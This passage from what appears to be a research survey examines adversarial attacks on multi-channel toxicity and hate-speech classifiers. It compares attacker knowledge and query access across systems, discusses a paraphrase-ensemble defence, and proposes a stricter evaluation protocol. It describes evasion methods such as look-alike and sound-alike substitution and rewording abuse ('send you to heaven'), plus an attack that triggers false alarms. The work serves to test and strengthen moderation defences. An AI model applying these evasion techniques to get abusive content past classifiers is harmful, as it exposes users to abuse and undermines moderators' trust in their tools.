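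Some attacks described as adaptive are also fairly weak. *Optimus* (2025), which presents a method for reducing toxicity when developers fine-tune chatbots, tests it against an "adaptive" attacker. This attacker cannot query the toxicity classifier and instead tunes texts against a substitute, which is a transfer attack by the definitions used here.

One recent defence adds rewordings of the text instead of its shape or sound. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, ask a language model to rewrite each post several times with the same meaning. Several detectors then score the original and every rewording. If $p_{ij}$ is the score that detector $j$ gives to version $i$, the final score is a weighted average:

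$$p = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, p_{ij}$$

A trained network sets the weights $w_{ij}$. The starting assumption is that a version is more reliable when the detectors agree on it, and that a detector is more reliable when it scores all versions alike. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack when detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

They also prove a lower limit on the probability of a correct result, which rises with the number of rewordings. The proof assumes that the language model preserves the post's meaning. The rewordings all come from the same string, so if the model misinterprets a disguised insult, every version may contain the same mistake. An adaptive attacker would try to cause errors in the language model and the detectors together.

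Attackers can also reword the text themselves. In an example from Chai and colleagues, a classifier misses "I want to kill you" once it becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today". Glyph and phonetic channels offer little protection here, as with other attacks that replace words. Success rates for such attacks vary widely. Chai and colleagues cite 15.7% against a BERT misinformation detector and 90.7% against the hate-speech model HateBERT.

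### How strong the tested attackers were

The table compares the main attacks on the systems in the earlier sections. The last two rows show attacks on single-representation classifiers for comparison.

| System | What the attacker knew | Queries to the defended system | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual embeddings, Eger and colleagues | Lists of look-alikes | None | Random characters, at a set rate |
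| BERT with the CDAE, Kurita and colleagues | A public dataset of rated comments | None | Words common in toxic comments, plus added neutral text |
| SWE2, Mou and colleagues | A separate sentence-embedding model | None | One word per tweet |
| TextShield, Li and colleagues | Confidence scores from the whole system | About 60 per success | Up to four perturbations of six types |
| RoCBert, Su and colleagues | The classifier's outputs | Yes | Up to 20% of the text, with five types of edit |
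| RoChBert, Zhang and colleagues | The classifier's outputs | Yes | Look-alikes and sound-alikes, in up to 20% of characters or without limit |
| MMBERT, Xue and colleagues | Nothing about the classifier | None | Fixed sound-alike and emoji versions of each post |
| OCR before a classifier, Boucher and colleagues | The whole system's outputs | Yes | Up to five small marks |
| BERT-type classifiers, Bespalov and colleagues | The classifier's scores | Yes | Up to 10% of words, with letter edits, look-alikes or similar words |

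Among the systems with several channels, only TextShield, RoCBert and RoChBert were tested against an attacker who could query them. All three had also been trained on much the same kinds of edit as the attacker used. Their results therefore show how well they resist an attacker who chooses more cleverly where to edit, but give little evidence about new kinds of disguise. No attacker of a multi-channel system in the table used the model's internal calculations.

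These differences also prevent a ranking by attack success rate. MMBERT's 94.3% accuracy on a fixed benchmark can't be compared with TextShield's 22% to 29% attack success rates.

### A test that would settle more

A better test would compare three versions of the same classifier: one with text alone, one with all the channels, and one with enough extra copies of the text channel to match the full model's size. All three would train on the same ordinary and disguised comments, so that a gain from the training data couldn't be mistaken for a gain from the channels. The attacker would then run a fresh attack on each version, including any correction program it uses.

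The attacker should be able to make several edits to the same word, reword the comment and add text. At least one type of disguise the attacker uses should be missing from the training data. The attacker should also try more than one search method, including an attack on a simplified copy of the classifier.

Testers should state how many queries the attacker may send and what the classifier returns for each one. TextShield's attacker received a confidence score for every query, but someone posting on a real site usually learns only whether the comment stays up. Testers could report the attacker's success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, once with scores and once with only the final decision. A separate test that gives the attacker full access to the model would show how much of the protection depends on keeping the model secret.

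People should then read the altered comments without seeing the originals, mixed with harmless ones so that they cannot assume every comment is abusive. TextShield's adaptive test relied on a program to check that the meaning had survived, and such a program can make mistakes of its own. An attack should count only if the classifier misses the comment and readers still recognise the abuse:

$$\text{readable success rate} = \frac{\text{texts that evade the classifier and remain recognisably abusive}}{\text{correctly classified abusive texts attacked}}$$

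If 700 of 2,000 altered comments evade the classifier but readers recognise the abuse in only 560 of them, the attack's success rate is 28%, not 35%. Testers should also use a separate program to check that every altered text stays within the agreed limits. The first version of the 2024 attack on the multi-resolution image defence had a bug that allowed changes ten times too large, and one of the defence's developers found it.

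False alarms need equal attention, because a classifier can lower the success rate of attacks just by flagging more comments. Testers could first set each version's threshold so that all versions flag the same share of ordinary harmless comments, such as 2%. They would then measure false alarms on harmless words that look or sound like insults, playful spellings, and harmless comments disguised in the same ways as the abusive ones.

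A second attacker could try to cause false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes edits that make a detector report tampering while the classifier still gives the right answer, which could lead moderators to distrust the system. The researchers tested the attack on three detectors, four classifiers and four datasets. A system that treats disagreement between channels as a warning sign could have the same weakness.

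With 2,000 attacked comments per version and success rates near 30%, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 percentage points between two versions. The test could therefore easily detect an effect as large as the one reported in TextShield, where adding intermediate fusion to correction lowered the attack success rate on abuse by 15.6 points for TextCNN.
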